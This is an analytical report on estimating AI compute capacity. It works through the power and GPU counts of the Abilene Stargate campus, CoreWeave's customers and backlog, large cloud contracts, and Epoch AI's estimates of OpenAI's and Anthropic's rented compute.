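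The same arithmetic would have cast doubt on an earlier plan. In July 2024, Crusoe expected each building to hold up to 100,000 GPUs, according to insideHPC's *Crusoe to Build 200MW AI Data Center* (2024). If both buildings were full, their combined 200 MW would have provided 1 kW per GPU, which is less than a B200 draws by itself.

For most sites the number of chips is unknown, and Epoch AI works backwards from power:

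number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

For one Abilene building, this gives 103 MW ÷ (1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14), or about 49,200 GPUs, close to Crusoe's figure of 50,000. The calculation requires knowing the type of chip. When this isn't disclosed, Epoch AI infers it from its estimates of what the owner had bought a quarter earlier, so any error in those estimates carries over to the figure for the building. Using these estimates could also make the calculation circular, because Epoch AI's figure for xAI's chips came from xAI's data centres. To avoid this, Epoch AI uses only the ownership estimates that don't depend on the data centre database.

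### Permits for turbines and generators

A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup generators pollute the air. The permit application usually lists the generators and their capacity. It may also include blueprints, as the one for Abilene's first two buildings does.

Texas records list the Stargate site in Abilene as "Longhorn Data Center", so a search for "Stargate" or "OpenAI" could easily miss it. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Federal Operating Permit* names the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association as the holder. A consultant's letter about the change of ownership, *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025), also went to two Crusoe employees. This link to Crusoe and the coordinates in the permit are enough to match the records to the satellite images.

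The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* lists five gas turbines of 34.1 MW each. An earlier application covered ten turbines, for "primary and backup power", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus*. The September 2025 image showed five turbines in place and five under construction. If all ten are the same size, they can supply 341 MW, close to the 350 MW capacity of the plant that Crusoe described.

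Builders often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, in which case generator capacity gives an estimate of facility power. At Abilene this works only for the first phase. Dividing the generators' 341 MW between two buildings gives a plausible 170 MW each, but dividing it among all eight gives 43 MW each, far too little for 50,000 GPUs. The later buildings depend mostly on the grid. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity well below peak demand is becoming more common at the largest AI data centres.

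Another permit application at the site, by Crusoe, can't be turned into a capacity estimate. The summary from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality gives emissions but no megawatts, and emissions depend on the type of engine and how many hours it runs as well as on capacity. The proposed nitrogen oxide emissions are about ten times those of the five turbines. Scaling up by that ratio would imply about 1.7 GW of generation, more than the whole campus needs.

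### Six estimates for one building

Epoch AI compared six sources on Abilene's power, some of them direct reports and others based on its cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value, which is 6% above the lowest figure and 23% below the highest.

Company figures also support the lower part of the range. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 50,000 B200s need 147 MW. Dividing the announced total of 1.2 GW by eight buildings gives 150 MW each. If each building needed 190 MW, the campus would need 1.52 GW, well above its 1.2 GW grid connection, though the gas turbines could just about make up the difference.

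Crusoe supplied both the chip count and the 1.2 GW figure, so the two are less independent than they look. It could have rounded both, or calculated one from the other. The cooling equipment provides separate evidence, but with a wider margin of error.

The conversion from IT to facility power is also uncertain. Going from 103 to 147 MW implies a peak PUE of 1.43, while Crusoe designs its data centres for an average PUE of 1.2 to 1.3. Both may be right, since air-cooled chillers use the most power on the hottest days of a Texas summer. The 103 MW figure is more certain than the 147 MW one, so comparisons with other sites should use it where possible.

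### How accurate the cooling model is

Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases it compared the cooling model's estimates with a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, and the estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the reference.

That range probably understates the model's errors, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on this reference data. The largest error was higher before the tuning. A fairer test would use sites that were not used in the tuning. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates.

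Additional analysis by Epoch AI suggests a wider margin, with 80% of its IT power estimates falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the cooling model gave 103 MW for a building, there would be an 80% chance that the true figure was between 74 and 144 MW. The error could in principle be larger, because a cooling unit's capacity can range from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

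Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another is a more serious problem. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size because they don't evaporate water. The unrealistic estimate made the mistake noticeable, but an error of the same proportion at a small building might have produced a believable number.

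Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans on the outside, so the cooling model doesn't cover them, even though one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. For now, researchers have to rely on permits, company statements and chip counts instead. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

Estimates can also mistakenly include ordinary data centres that aren't used for AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed five ordinary data centres and a tent-like building from its estimate for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, after an industry expert explained that they weren't part of the AI cluster. This lowered its estimate of the site's planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

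Ordinary satellite images are also of little help in detecting outages. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites reporting by The Information that Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Thermal images from drones, which Epoch AI sometimes uses, could show such an outage, but only if a drone happened to fly over during it.

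### Who owns and uses Abilene

Company statements and press reports identify Crusoe as the builder and landlord, Oracle as the chip owner and operator, and OpenAI as the user. Counting fans in images cannot establish these roles. Crusoe owns the facility jointly with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, according to The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega facility*. Oracle has agreed to lease the site for 15 years, according to DBTA's *Oracle Makes $40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas*. Lancium, an energy company, developed the land and the grid connection.

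Crusoe is particularly confusing because it also runs its own AI cloud. Abilene's 824 MW doesn't count toward that cloud's capacity, since the chips there belong to Oracle. According to Crusoe, most of its own cloud's GPUs were in Iceland in 2024.

The capacity measured at Abilene also depends on where the site's boundary is drawn, because two adjacent projects may look like a single campus from above. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but dropped the idea, and Microsoft then took the adjacent 900 MW.

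### Checking the $40 billion chip order

According to Deccan Chronicle's *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*, the Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle would spend around $40 billion on about 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for the site. That is about $100,000 per chip. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) treats these as superchips with two GPUs each, which would make 800,000 GPUs.

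We can test both readings against Epoch AI's estimate that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At 2.09 kW per GPU, that is about $54,000 per GPU.

| | If "chip" means one GPU | If "chip" means a superchip |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Reported price per GPU | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected hardware cost | $22 billion | $44 billion |
| IT power needed | 837 MW | 1,674 MW |

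The figure of 400,000 chips is probably correct as a count of GPUs. The $40 billion price fits 800,000 GPUs well, but that many would need about twice the IT power of the finished campus. Crusoe's plan for eight buildings with up to 50,000 GPUs each also gives a total of up to 400,000. The $40 billion is nearly double what 400,000 GPUs should have cost.

Someone may have multiplied the number of GPUs by the price of a superchip. The total may also have covered more than the chips at Abilene, such as orders for other sites. Including the buildings wouldn't fully explain the difference, since Epoch AI estimates the cost of the entire campus at $31.2 billion. $100,000 shouldn't be used as the price of a Blackwell GPU.

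### Oracle's September 2026 figures

On Oracle's earnings call of 10 September, Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, said that the six buildings it had delivered represented 618 MW and 75% of the campus's capacity (quoted in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*). That works out to 103 MW per building and 824 MW in total, the same as the figures calculated from Crusoe's numbers.

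The call also helps estimate the total number of GPUs. Magouyrk said that Oracle delivered 131,000 to Abilene from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, which implies about 69,000 for that quarter. Oracle had delivered more than 96,000 by the end of November 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure*. The total is at least 296,000, close to the 300,000 that six buildings should hold. Dividing 618 MW by 296,000 gives 2,088 W per GPU, almost exactly what the chip model assumes for a B200.

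This match is partly luck, because the sum leaves out any deliveries from December to February. Excluding those months, Oracle had delivered about 165,000 GPUs by the end of May, but four full buildings hold 200,000. Unless about 35,000 more arrived over the winter, Buildings 3 and 4 weren't yet full on 23 May, when Epoch AI lists them as fully operational.

Epoch AI assumes that the "delivered" chips were installed and ready to use, because Oracle owns the chips but not the building. The assumption is probably correct for most of the site, since Magouyrk also said that OpenAI's recently released GPT-6 Astra had trained there. But his statement doesn't show that the GPUs delivered in August were running by September.

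Magouyrk's figures for Oracle as a whole are harder to reconcile with the chip model. He said Oracle had delivered 850 MW of AI capacity, with more than 300,000 GPUs, since the end of May. That is at most 2.8 kW per GPU, compared with 2.1 kW at Abilene. He may have been giving facility power for Oracle and IT power for Abilene, or some of the other chips may need more power than a B200.

Fewer than half of those 300,000 GPUs went to Abilene, so even a perfect estimate of Oracle's best-known site would leave out most of the GPUs the company added that summer.

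### What the database leaves out

Epoch AI's data centre database covered 13 US sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when it launched in November 2025. Coverage reached 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December 2026, coverage was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

The percentage is the capacity at the listed sites divided by an estimate of global deployed capacity based on chip sales. Both numbers are uncertain, which helps explain the wide interval. The missing share could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

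Epoch AI mostly excludes data centres that opened before 2024 from its database, and gives priority to the largest sites. Many buildings under 100 MW are therefore missing, including some that belong to hyperscalers. Epoch AI sets a lower bar for sites outside the United States, so the database may include a foreign site but omit a larger American one.

Providers that rent space in someone else's building are the hardest to measure this way. In 2024, Crusoe had 5 MW for its cloud at a data centre in Culpeper, Virginia, owned by Equinix, a large data centre landlord. That could power about 3,400 H100s if all of it is IT power. A satellite image shows the cooling equipment for the whole building, but not how much each tenant uses. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* lists ChronoScale with 6,144 H100s in third-party data centres in three states. The GPUs need about 9 MW in total, less than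 a tenth of the power of one Abilene building.

Satellite images may help find some of the buildings that hold the Nvidia chips in the "Other" group, but identifying the provider inside usually requires a lease, a filing or a press release. Images can't be used to find companies that only re-rent other providers' GPUs, because these companies have no equipment of their own.

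## Cloud contracts of Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI: identifying a provider's customers

Researchers identify a provider's customers from documents, because satellite images can't show who is using the chips. The table ranks the main kinds of document from most to least reliable.

| Evidence | Who the customer is | Size | Dates | Exclusive use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed contract or exhibit | Legal name | Usually a maximum value, sometimes chips | Start and end | Only if a clause grants it |
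| Customer-concentration note in the accounts | A letter, no name | Share of revenue | Period covered | Not shown |
| Joint announcement | Both names | Rounded value, power or chips | Signing date, planned end | Rarely shown |
| Provider's case study or remark on a call | A name | Seldom given | Often undated | Not shown |
| Anonymous press report | A name, unconfirmed | Sometimes the only known price | Plans that may change | Not shown |

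Filed contracts are the first source to check for a provider's customers because a company can be sued over a false filing. But a contract may name a company whose owner a researcher still has to trace. For example, Nscale's S-1 includes a contract for 2,304 GPUs at Glomfjord, Norway, and State of AI Report lists the renter as Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd.

Joint announcements often describe how the customer plans to use the chips. In April 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced that Meta would use $21 billion of capacity for inference, at several locations and partly on early Vera Rubin systems.

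Naming a customer in a case study or on an earnings call shows only that it does some business with the provider. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Michael Intrator named Caterpillar, Isomorphic Labs and two trading firms as customers but did not give the size of their contracts. Such information also goes out of date. State of AI Report still lists 22,000 GPUs at CoreWeave for the AI developer Inflection, but marks them "legacy".

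Press reports can be wrong about the number of GPUs even when they name the right companies. The Wall Street Journal reported a plan for ByteDance to rent 36,000 GB200s from Aolani Cloud in Malaysia. In September 2026, Aolani said that 22,000 new GPUs would bring its total to over 48,000. It therefore had about 26,000 at the time, so State of AI Report removed the 36,000 figure from its charts.

Hardly any of this evidence shows that a customer has a site to itself. Anthropic's agreement to take all of Colossus 1 is an exception. At Lambda, a US neocloud, Microsoft shares a cluster of 10,000 GB300s with other customers.

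### CoreWeave's Customer A and Customer B

US accounting rules require a company to disclose the revenue share of any customer that accounts for 10% or more, but not the customer's name. CoreWeave did name its largest customer, Microsoft, in its 2025 prospectus. Microsoft accounted for 35% of revenue in 2023, according to Lockwood, and 62% in 2024. An unnamed second customer accounted for 15% in 2024. Runtime's *So you wanna be an AI cloud provider* guessed that it was Meta because the prospectus mentioned Meta so often. That is weak evidence, since a company may prefer to mention its most famous customers.

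CoreWeave's quarterly reports identify customers by letter. The table converts the percentages into dollars, using CoreWeave's first-quarter report (2026) and the later figures collected in *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026).

| Quarter | Total revenue | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $982 million | 72%, or $707 million | under 10% |
| July–September 2025 | $1,365 million | 67%, or $915 million | under 10% |
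| January–March 2026 | $2,078 million | 45%, or $935 million | 20%, or $416 million |
| April–June 2026 | $2,575 million | 36%, or $927 million | 26%, or $670 million |
| July–September 2026 | $3,661 million | 24%, or $879 million | 30%, or $1,098 million |

CoreWeave warns that the same letter may refer to different customers in different periods, so Sean does not interpret the fall from 67% to 24% as one customer's decline.

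For 2026, though, we can test whether CoreWeave reassigned the letters between quarters. Customer A's three quarterly amounts add up to $2,741 million, or 33% of CoreWeave's revenue for the nine months, and Customer B's add up to 26%. Both percentages match the ones CoreWeave reported for the nine months, which they wouldn't if the letters had been reassigned.

Customer A's identity in 2025 is less certain, but its bill has stayed close to $0.9 billion a quarter since the summer of that year, as it would for a customer with a fixed amount of capacity on a take-or-pay contract. Customer A is therefore probably Microsoft throughout. Its share of CoreWeave's revenue fell by almost two-thirds while its payments fell by only 4%, because CoreWeave's other business grew quickly.

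Customer B could be Meta or OpenAI. CoreWeave has said it expects both to be significant customers. The State of AI Report lists OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave at $22.4 billion, which would average $1.1 billion a quarter over about five years. Meta's $35.2 billion would average $1.5 billion a quarter over about six years. Customer B's $1.1 billion is consistent with OpenAI if all its contracted capacity is running, or with Meta if some of its capacity is not yet running.

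CoreWeave's report for the first quarter of 2026 mentions only one OpenAI order, for up to $6.5 billion through May 2031. A researcher who relied on that report alone would miss about 70% of the OpenAI total.

### Why backlog doesn't measure chips

| End of | Backlog | Active power |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $99.4 billion | about 1 GW |
| June 2026 | about $104 billion | 1.5 GW |
| September 2026 | $132.5 billion | over 1.7 GW |

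The September backlog figure comes from *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Nearly all of CoreWeave's backlog consists of "remaining performance obligations", the accounting term for the contract price of services it hasn't yet delivered. These stood at $98.8 billion in March, after deductions for expected service credits and revenue lost to late delivery. The rest is other revenue that CoreWeave expects from committed contracts.

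Backlog rises when customers sign contracts and falls as CoreWeave delivers the service:

new commitments = closing backlog − opening backlog + revenue earned from commitments

About 98% of CoreWeave's revenue comes from commitments. If we ignore cancellations and changes to old contracts, it therefore signed about $7 billion of new business from April to June and $32 billion from July to September. Part of the difference is timing, since the June figure excludes more than $25 billion of commitments that customers signed early in the next quarter (CoreWeave, 2026).

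In the spring, CoreWeave switched on more power than in any previous quarter. Its active power grew by about half, while its backlog rose by only 5%. In the summer, active power grew by 13% and backlog by 27%. Someone tracking the company only by its backlog would have thought the spring was a slow quarter.

A provider's backlog and its hardware can diverge. Running a chip for a year uses up a year of backlog, but the provider still has the chip. Renewing a contract for old chips adds backlog without adding hardware, as does raising prices on new contracts. Delays can postpone new hardware without changing the backlog. Gerut (2025) reported that when a data-centre developer fell behind in 2025, CoreWeave's delivery dates moved but the value of the affected contract stayed the same.

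CoreWeave's schedule also shows that much of the capacity was not yet running. In March it expected to earn 36% of its remaining performance obligations, or $35.6 billion, over the following two years. That is an average of $4.4 billion a quarter, more than twice its quarterly revenue at the time. It expected to earn another 25% only after four years.

Dividing backlog by a typical price doesn't show how much capacity is under contract unless the contract length is also known. CoreWeave earned about $2.3 million per active megawatt in the third quarter of 2026, or $9.2 million a year. At that rate, $132.5 billion of backlog pays for about 14,400 megawatt-years, which could be 1.7 GW for eight and a half years or 4.6 GW for just over three.

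Backlog is also less certain than money already received. In March, CoreWeave held $7.5 billion that customers had paid or been billed for in advance, about 8% of its remaining performance obligations. In November, it expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over three months. More than $3 billion of that was for infrastructure already running, according to Global Data Center Hub.

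### Contracts in dollars, megawatts and GPUs

Four of the largest contracts are hard to compare because the companies published different quantities. State of AI Report lists them as follows:

| Customer and provider | Published size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Oracle | $300 billion, about 4.5 GW | OpenAI statement and press |
| Microsoft and IREN | $9.7 billion, 200 MW | IREN press release |
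| Microsoft and Nscale | 200,000 GB300 GPUs | Nscale press release |
| Meta and CoreWeave | $35.2 billion | Press, confirmed by filings |

Only the Meta total is fully documented in filings. It combines two orders under a master agreement from December 2023. The first, dated 25 September 2025, commits Meta to up to $14.2 billion through December 2031, according to Converge Digest. The second, from March 2026, adds about $21 billion and runs to December 2032. The $21 billion includes an option from an earlier order that Meta has since exercised, so adding the option separately would count it twice.

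Meta's payments depend on CoreWeave delivering the capacity and keeping it available, and either company can terminate an order for cause. The $35.2 billion is therefore close to the most Meta would pay under these two orders. It adds up their values when they were signed, so it doesn't show how much Meta still owes.

The Oracle and IREN deals were each announced as covering about five years, and IREN announced that Microsoft would prepay 20%. Spread over five years, Microsoft's contract with IREN comes to $9.7 million per megawatt a year, close to CoreWeave's average of $9.2 million. OpenAI's contract with Oracle comes to $13.3 million. The Oracle figure may be higher because Oracle is supplying newer and more expensive chips, or because the $300 billion covers something beyond the 4.5 GW. If the 4.5 GW is facility power, the price per megawatt of IT power is even higher.

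The next table compares all four by estimated IT power. Estimates based on a reported power figure are again ranges, because the figure could be either facility power, at a peak PUE of 1.4, or IT power. The Nscale estimate uses 2.26 kW per GPU, the figure for a B300. The Meta estimate spreads the contract's value evenly over six years and converts it to power at the Oracle and CoreWeave rates.

| Customer and provider | Estimated IT power | Equivalent in B300s |
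|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Oracle | 3,200–4,500 MW | 1.4–2.0 million |
| Microsoft and IREN | 143–200 MW | 63,000–89,000 |
| Microsoft and Nscale | 450 MW | 200,000 |
| Meta and CoreWeave | 440–640 MW | 195,000–280,000 |

Meta's row is the least certain, although its contract is the best documented. Even when a filing gives a contract's value to the nearest hundred million dollars, the number of chips can still be uncertain by 40%. The GPU column uses a common unit and is not a count of actual chips, since Meta's later capacity includes Vera Rubin systems.

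It's unclear from the contract price whether IREN's 200 MW is IT power or facility power. The price works out to about $2.50 per GPU-hour if it's IT power and $3.50 if it's facility power, and both are believable for a Blackwell GPU.

The table also compares contracts rather than working machines. Of the 200,000 GPUs that Nscale promised Microsoft, State of AI Report counts only about 12,600 (roughly 6%) as deployed, all at Sines.

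### How one chip enters three totals

Microsoft rented chips from CoreWeave because its own cloud couldn't supply enough to meet demand driven by OpenAI, according to Sacra's *Microsoft buys GPUs from CoreWeave*. Three companies (CoreWeave, Microsoft and OpenAI) could then count the same chips, as at Abilene.

Suppose CoreWeave owns 100,000 GPUs and rents 10,000 of them to Microsoft, which owns 500,000 of its own. OpenAI owns none and rents 40,000 from Microsoft, including the 10,000 from CoreWeave.

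| Company | Owns | Rents from others | Rents to others | Might advertise | Keeps after rentals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 100,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Microsoft | 500,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 510,000 | 470,000 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 600,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 650,000 | 600,000 |

The advertised figures overstate the total by 50,000 GPUs. They count CoreWeave's 10,000 rented GPUs three times and double-count the 30,000 that OpenAI rents from Microsoft's own stock.

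A simple rule prevents this: add up chips by owner only, and record every rental as a link between companies rather than as more chips. To see who has the use of the chips, calculate each company's capacity as

chips owned + chips rented from others − chips rented to others

These amounts add up to the number of chips owned if the data include both sides of each rental. In this example, smaller CoreWeave customers would use the remaining 90,000 chips, so more complete data would list those chips under them.

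The State of AI Report follows a similar rule, listing chips under their "owner/operator" and renters separately. But ChronoScale leases the H100s it operates, so a list by owner would count them under the leasing company and a list by operator would count them under ChronoScale. Either method works if applied consistently.

Adding up every provider's backlog also overstates how much the final users have promised to spend. OpenAI has committed $250 billion to Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft has committed $9.7 billion to IREN. If Microsoft used IREN's chips to serve OpenAI, both providers' backlogs would include payment for the same computing.

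### Suppliers and rivals as customers

Nvidia has three ties to CoreWeave. It makes all of CoreWeave's GPUs, because CoreWeave's customers require Nvidia chips in their contracts. It also invested $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026, and its stake was close to 13% in August, according to *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026). Finally, it has agreed to pay for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, under a $6.3 billion order that runs to April 2032.

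Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes that order as making Nvidia a "demand insurer" for CoreWeave's leftover capacity. Spread over the order's term of about six and a half years, $6.3 billion would pay for only roughly 100 MW at CoreWeave's average revenue per megawatt, or about 6% of its active power. In a slump lasting a single year, the same sum would pay for nearly 700 MW.

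These ties raise the concern that Nvidia is paying for demand for its own chips. CoreWeave can spend Nvidia's investment on GPUs, and lenders may be more willing to finance additional GPUs if Nvidia has promised to rent the unused ones. The amounts suggest that Nvidia's investment funds only a small part of CoreWeave's growth, since CoreWeave plans to spend $37–39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, about 19 times Nvidia's investment that year. The effect of these ties on CoreWeave's ability to borrow is harder to measure.

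A researcher should record Nvidia as a guarantor until it uses the capacity. Listing it as an ordinary customer would credit Nvidia with chips that CoreWeave may have rented to someone else. CoreWeave seems to allow for such resale, since it deducts from its remaining performance obligations an estimate of the committed capacity it has the right to resell.

A rent guarantee alone doesn't make the guarantor a tenant, or show that the building contains the guarantor's chips. In August 2025, for example, Google agreed to back $1.8 billion of the lease payments that Fluidstack, a neocloud, owed to the data-centre owner TeraWulf, and received the right to buy about 8% of TeraWulf.

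Some providers also rent computing capacity to their rivals. CoreWeave warns investors that its customers may compete with it or build their own infrastructure, as Microsoft already does. SpaceX rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic while developing Grok, a rival to Anthropic's Claude.

The reported price for Colossus 1 looks too high for that site alone. At $2 an hour for each Hopper and $3 for each Blackwell, its 230,000 GPUs would bring in about $360 million a month. Anthropic reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month, or about $7.45 per GPU-hour. It may have paid a large premium to get so many chips at once, but State of AI Report also lists Anthropic as a renter at Colossus 2, so the payment may well include capacity there. Neither company's announcement of the Colossus 1 deal includes the $1.25 billion figure, which shouldn't be used as a market price until it's clear what it covers.

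### Fields for a customer record

A record should allow for these complications without forcing the researcher to guess. Here is how two of the ties above would look:

| Field | Meta and CoreWeave | Microsoft and Nscale at Sines |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and operator | CoreWeave | Nscale |
| Customer | Meta | Microsoft |
| End user | Meta (likely) | Unknown |
| Chips or power | Not published; 440–640 MW estimated | Over 12,600 GB300s |
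| Value | Up to $35.2 billion | Not published for this site |
| Dates | Signed September 2025 and March 2026; ends December 2031 and 2032 | Active by September 2026 |
| Stage | Contracted; active share unknown | Active |
| Part of a larger contract | Two orders under a 2023 agreement | Probably the 200,000-GPU agreement |
| Other ties | None recorded | None recorded |
| Source | CoreWeave filings | Nscale's S-1, through State of AI Report |
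| Confidence | Confident on parties and value, speculative on power | Confident on chips, likely on customer |

The field for a larger contract keeps anyone from counting Sines as a separate purchase on top of the 200,000 GPUs. Each fact needs its own confidence rating, because a single rating for the Meta contract would cover both its well-documented value and a rough estimate of its power.

The customer and the end user also need separate fields, even when they are currently the same company. If Meta goes ahead with selling AI computing, another company could use some of the chips Meta rents from CoreWeave, with no change to Meta's contract with CoreWeave.

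## OpenAI and Anthropic: estimating how much rented compute a customer uses

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the biggest customers of AI clouds and own very little of the hardware they run on. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, as Global Data Center Hub reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The whole sum would have bought about 10,000 Blackwell GPUs at about $47,000 each. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the same six months was $8.9 billion.

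Each supplier's accounts show only part of a customer's spending on compute. Epoch AI takes CoreWeave's Customer B to be OpenAI, but the $416 million that Customer B paid in the first quarter of 2026 was probably less than a tenth of OpenAI's compute bill. OpenAI paid Microsoft far more. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion, with close to half paid to Microsoft. Some of the money paid to Microsoft may not have been for computing, and dollar figures still have to be converted into numbers of chips.

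Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each developer has available for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns the chips. A rented chip counts as used even when it is idle.

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total power over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW at the end of 2024, and estimated 1.9 GW for the end of 2025.

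Epoch AI's power model starts from OpenAI's own count of 1,900 MW and makes two small adjustments. The first allows for the chance that this figure is facility power rather than IT power. The second allows for errors in the count, which Epoch AI thinks is slightly more likely to be too low than too high. The resulting median is 1,950 MW of IT power.

Next, the model divides this power among chip types. OpenAI used almost only Nvidia chips in 2025 and rents them on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that old chips stay in the fleet and that each year's additions match Nvidia's sales mix about a quarter earlier. By the end of 2025, this gives about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell. One can check the conversion by hand:

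IT power: (1.48 × 1,453 W) + 2,090 W = about 4,240 W

Computing capacity: 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e

4.01 H100e ÷ 4,240 W = about 945 H100e per megawatt

At that rate, 1,950 MW would supply 1.84 million H100e. The full model's estimate is lower, at 1.74 million (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), probably because it also includes older A100 GPUs, which do much less 8-bit arithmetic per watt.

The same method gives 103,000 H100e for the end of 2023. OpenAI's computing capacity therefore grew about 17-fold in two years. Its power grew only 9.5-fold because newer chips provide more computing capacity per watt.

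### What makes the interval wide

The next table starts from the median of 1.74 million H100e and varies one input at a time across its 90% range.

| Input | Range | Resulting H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding of the 1.9 GW | 34 MW either way | 1.71–1.77 million |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | 0.90–1.20 times | 1.51–2.01 million |
| Deployment lag | 2 quarters to half a quarter | 1.44–2.02 million |
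| Power for equipment outside the servers | 1.35–1.00 times server power | 1.47–1.98 million |
| Facility power instead of IT power | peak PUE of 1.7–1.1 | 1.02–1.58 million |

Rounding hardly affects the 2025 figure, since an error of 50 MW would be under 3% of the total. The same error would be 25% of the 2023 figure, which OpenAI published only as "0.2 GW".

As with CoreWeave, a longer deployment lag means an older fleet. A lag of two quarters would give OpenAI about 17% less computing from the same power.

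Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power. Including this possibility barely changes the median, but it lowers the bottom of the 90% interval for IT power from about 1,690 MW to about 1,440 MW. Half of the facility-power runs, or 5% of all the model's runs, fall below that lower figure.

The 10% weight is open to question. Epoch AI prefers IT power partly because facility power leads to a "surprisingly low" total of just over 1 million H100e, but that total requires a peak PUE near 1.7. The total would be 1.24 million at a PUE of 1.4, and 1.45 million at 1.2, Epoch AI's usual assumption for hyperscalers. Neither of these totals is implausible. The better reason is that technology companies usually quote IT power, though OpenAI has not confirmed that it did.

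### The spending model

Epoch AI also estimates OpenAI's capacity from its reported spending on cloud computing, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Spending over a whole year says little about the chips in use on its last day, so Epoch AI first estimates the annual rate of spending at that point:

H100e = annual spending rate at year-end ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

If spending grew at a steady percentage rate, it was running at about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion at the end of 2025. Here are the results of the two models, with 90% intervals:

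| End of year | Power model | Spending model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

For 2025 the medians are only 6% apart, and Epoch AI calls the results virtually identical. For 2024 the spending model is 32% higher.

The close match in 2025 is partly luck. Both intervals are wide, and if they are realistic and the errors are independent, the medians should fall within 6% of each other only about one time in six. The models also give different growth rates for OpenAI's capacity in 2025, 4.5-fold in one and 3.2-fold in the other.

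The two models aren't fully independent either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains in a footnote that it treats OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power partly because that reading agrees with the spending estimate. This is a sensible way to interpret an ambiguous figure, but it means the agreement can't also count as separate confirmation of the result.

If OpenAI's spending grew steadily, the power model's 384,000 H100e for 2024 would mean that OpenAI was paying about $3 per H100e-hour, when one-year H100 rentals had fallen to the low $2s. OpenAI may have been locked into older prices, the reported spending may have covered more than chips, or spending may have jumped in 2025 rather than growing steadily. Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI disclosed its year-end power directly. That seems right, though the true figure for 2024 may well be above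 384,000.

Nvidia's annual report provides a looser check. It mentions an "AI research and deployment company", the phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, that accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the estimate of 1.74 million would be about 13% of the total. That share is consistent with a "meaningful" amount of revenue, but half that share would be too.

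### Anthropic's 1.4 GW

Anthropic has published no comparable series. Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* mistakenly attributes this figure to Anthropic.

OpenAI was using the memo to argue that its larger infrastructure gave it an advantage, so it had more reason to understate Anthropic's capacity than to exaggerate it. It may also not have known Anthropic's actual capacity. Epoch AI allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW, which also covers most of the risk that OpenAI meant facility power.

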